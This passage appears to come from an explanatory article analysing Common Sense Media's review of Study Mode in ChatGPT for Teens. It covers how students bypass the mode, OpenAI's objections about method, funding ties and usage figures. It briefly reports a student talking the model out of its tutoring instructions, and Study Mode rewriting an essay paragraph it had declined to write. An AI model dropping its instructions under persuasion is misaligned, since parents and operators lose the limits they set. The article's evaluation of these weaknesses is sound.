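The gap in how often the pop-up appeared, 43% versus 90%, is also hard to interpret because the two accounts differed in age, in whether they had a linked parent, and in how they entered Study Mode. The younger account used Study Hours, and the older one typed "@study".

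When testers didn't choose "Show me the answer", Study Mode typically guided them through the work. Common Sense Media doesn't give a leakage rate for these conversations, and it doesn't describe any testers who turned down the pop-up and then kept demanding the answer in the chat. Its results therefore can't be compared with the leakage rates from simulated students.

Testers checked ChatGPT's age estimation using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about subjects such as locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from parents. In some messages, they said the user was 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A week may be too short for the software to revise its estimate, and the accounts all belonged to testers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Still,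 a teenager who gives a false birth date could apparently go at least a week without homework reminders or Study Hours set by a parent.

On launch day, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how easily a student could bypass the reminder in the same chat, and whether a stuck student could get the answer in another mode or a logged-out session. The review answers the first question and shows that a student can get the answer by switching to ordinary ChatGPT. It doesn't report any homework tests in logged-out sessions.

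### A way out is different from a leak

Common Sense Media correctly concludes that Study Mode "was bypassable in every configuration we tested", but the testers did not talk the model out of its instructions, as that wording could suggest. A student did so in the StemChat conversation, and developers can try to prevent this with better training or a second check on each reply.

A student who clicks "Show me the answer" is using a feature OpenAI provided, so the answer is not a leak. A student who deletes "@study" doesn't need to persuade the model, because the message goes to ordinary ChatGPT, which has no instruction to withhold answers. Even a model that resisted every attack in the SHAPE tests would do the homework in both cases. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to change the product.

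The rewritten essay paragraph in the Edutopia test is closer to a leak, because Study Mode was on and had declined to write the essay. Keeping students from leaving Study Mode wouldn't be enough on its own, since the model can do a student's work without being asked.

Study Hours are harder to classify. A parent who sets them might reasonably think that the student can't get direct answers during those hours, and a student who deletes "@study" is then defeating the parent's purpose. But OpenAI's announcement said only that Study Mode would be on "by default" at the chosen times, and Common Sense Media accepts that the help page describes the feature accurately. The dispute is partly about whether a default is enough when a parent has chosen it.

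### OpenAI's reply on method

OpenAI objected to how Common Sense Media ran its tests. In a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company suggested that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. It told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before parents can receive safety alerts. Common Sense Media checked its test accounts and found that some had been linked for longer than that and some hadn't. It also says OpenAI confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

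This objection could matter a great deal for the findings about alerts, but it matters little for those about homework. Study Hours were clearly working on the linked account, because an "@study" prefix appeared and the testers deleted it. Ignoring a reminder, choosing "Show me the answer" and signing up as an adult don't depend on parental controls.

The review has weaknesses that matter more here, especially its narrow choice of assignments. Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its testers agreed, although it should be fairly easy to tell whether ChatGPT has completed a problem set.

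Funding is a less obvious source of bias. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that did the review. KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* adds that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Any influence from this funding would more likely have favored OpenAI.

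### Should students have a choice?

In its other reply, OpenAI told Education Week that it had designed Study Mode to give students agency, meaning control over their own learning, and had used feedback from teenagers and from experts in child development and learning. Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI assessments, answered that a button that gives the answer only makes it easy to get homework done.

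OpenAI has a point, because a student may have a good reason to want the answer, such as checking finished work. A student who can see the answer without leaving ChatGPT may return to Study Mode for the next problem.

But students won't necessarily use a choice in their own interest, as the chess players' overuse of their help button showed. Chess training isn't homework, but a teenager with an assignment due in 15 minutes (Common Sense Media's example) has at least as much reason to click. And if a parent has set Study Hours, the pop-up lets the teenager overrule a decision the parent thought they had made.

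How much this matters depends on how many teenagers want answers. Education Week cites a spring 2026 Common Sense Media survey in which 70% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they used AI tools for homework help. Education Week reports that 63% "of those teens" used AI to get answers on assignments, which is about 44% of all the teenagers surveyed if "those teens" means the 70%. The question doesn't distinguish students who copied answers from students who compared them with their own, and some may not have admitted to either.

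Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to remove the "Show me the answer" pop-up whenever Study Mode is on and to stop students from leaving Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix. OpenAI would have to make both changes, because either one alone would leave students the other way to get full answers. Even then, students could turn to another chatbot, and the principal in Weldon's article expects that teenagers who want shortcuts will find them.

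### Evidence that Study Mode helps

Whether stricter rules would be worthwhile also depends on how much students learn in Study Mode. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of tools like it, but gives no figures. Bonifacic reports that the company said randomised trials had produced positive results but declined to share the numbers.

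The claim may be true, but it is impossible to interpret without knowing how the trials were designed. "Performance" in OpenAI's trials could mean scores in practice or scores in an exam, and in the Turkish school experiment the hint-giving tutor raised only the practice scores. It also matters whether students could leave Study Mode during the trials, as they can at home. If they could not, the results would show what the tutoring can do, but would probably overstate how much it helps teenagers who can leave the mode with one click.

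InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), an article on a Greek news site, reports OpenAI figures showing that more than 180,000 teenagers used Study Mode in one week. Nearly 1.2 million used ChatGPT's interactive diagrams for mathematics and science in a week, more than six times as many.

OpenAI's *Learning never stops* reports more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework in the United States at the busiest time of the school year. If each of the 180,000 teenagers had sent as many as 100 messages in Study Mode, that would be 18 million, or about 4% of the total. This comparison is rough, because the larger figure isn't limited to teenagers and the two may cover different weeks and countries. But it suggests that students ask ChatGPT most of their schoolwork questions outside Study Mode, where they can get full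 answers without a workaround.

OpenAI also said that users with the teen version sent more education-related messages, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. If the company compared the same users before and after August, the start of the school year could explain the increase. By OpenAI's own count, Americans send at least 180 million schoolwork messages a week in summer and about two and a half times as many at the term-time peak.

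### Rival products and later changes

Students could also leave Google's and Anthropic's guided modes and return to ordinary replies without having to persuade the model. Google introduced Guided Learning in its Gemini chatbot in August 2025 as an option users selected from the tools in the chat. Anthropic first offered a learning mode for its chatbot, Claude, to universities in April 2025, and a few months later made it available to all users as one of several styles they could choose. The exits in ChatGPT for Teens attract more attention partly because OpenAI presents the product as a version for minors and gives parents some control over it.

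OpenAI doesn't appear to have removed the ways out of Study Mode since the review. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a help page updated in late October 2026, still says that homework reminders "may suggest study mode". It also says that a teenager or linked parent can choose when eligible new chats start in Study Mode, "without blocking access to ChatGPT".
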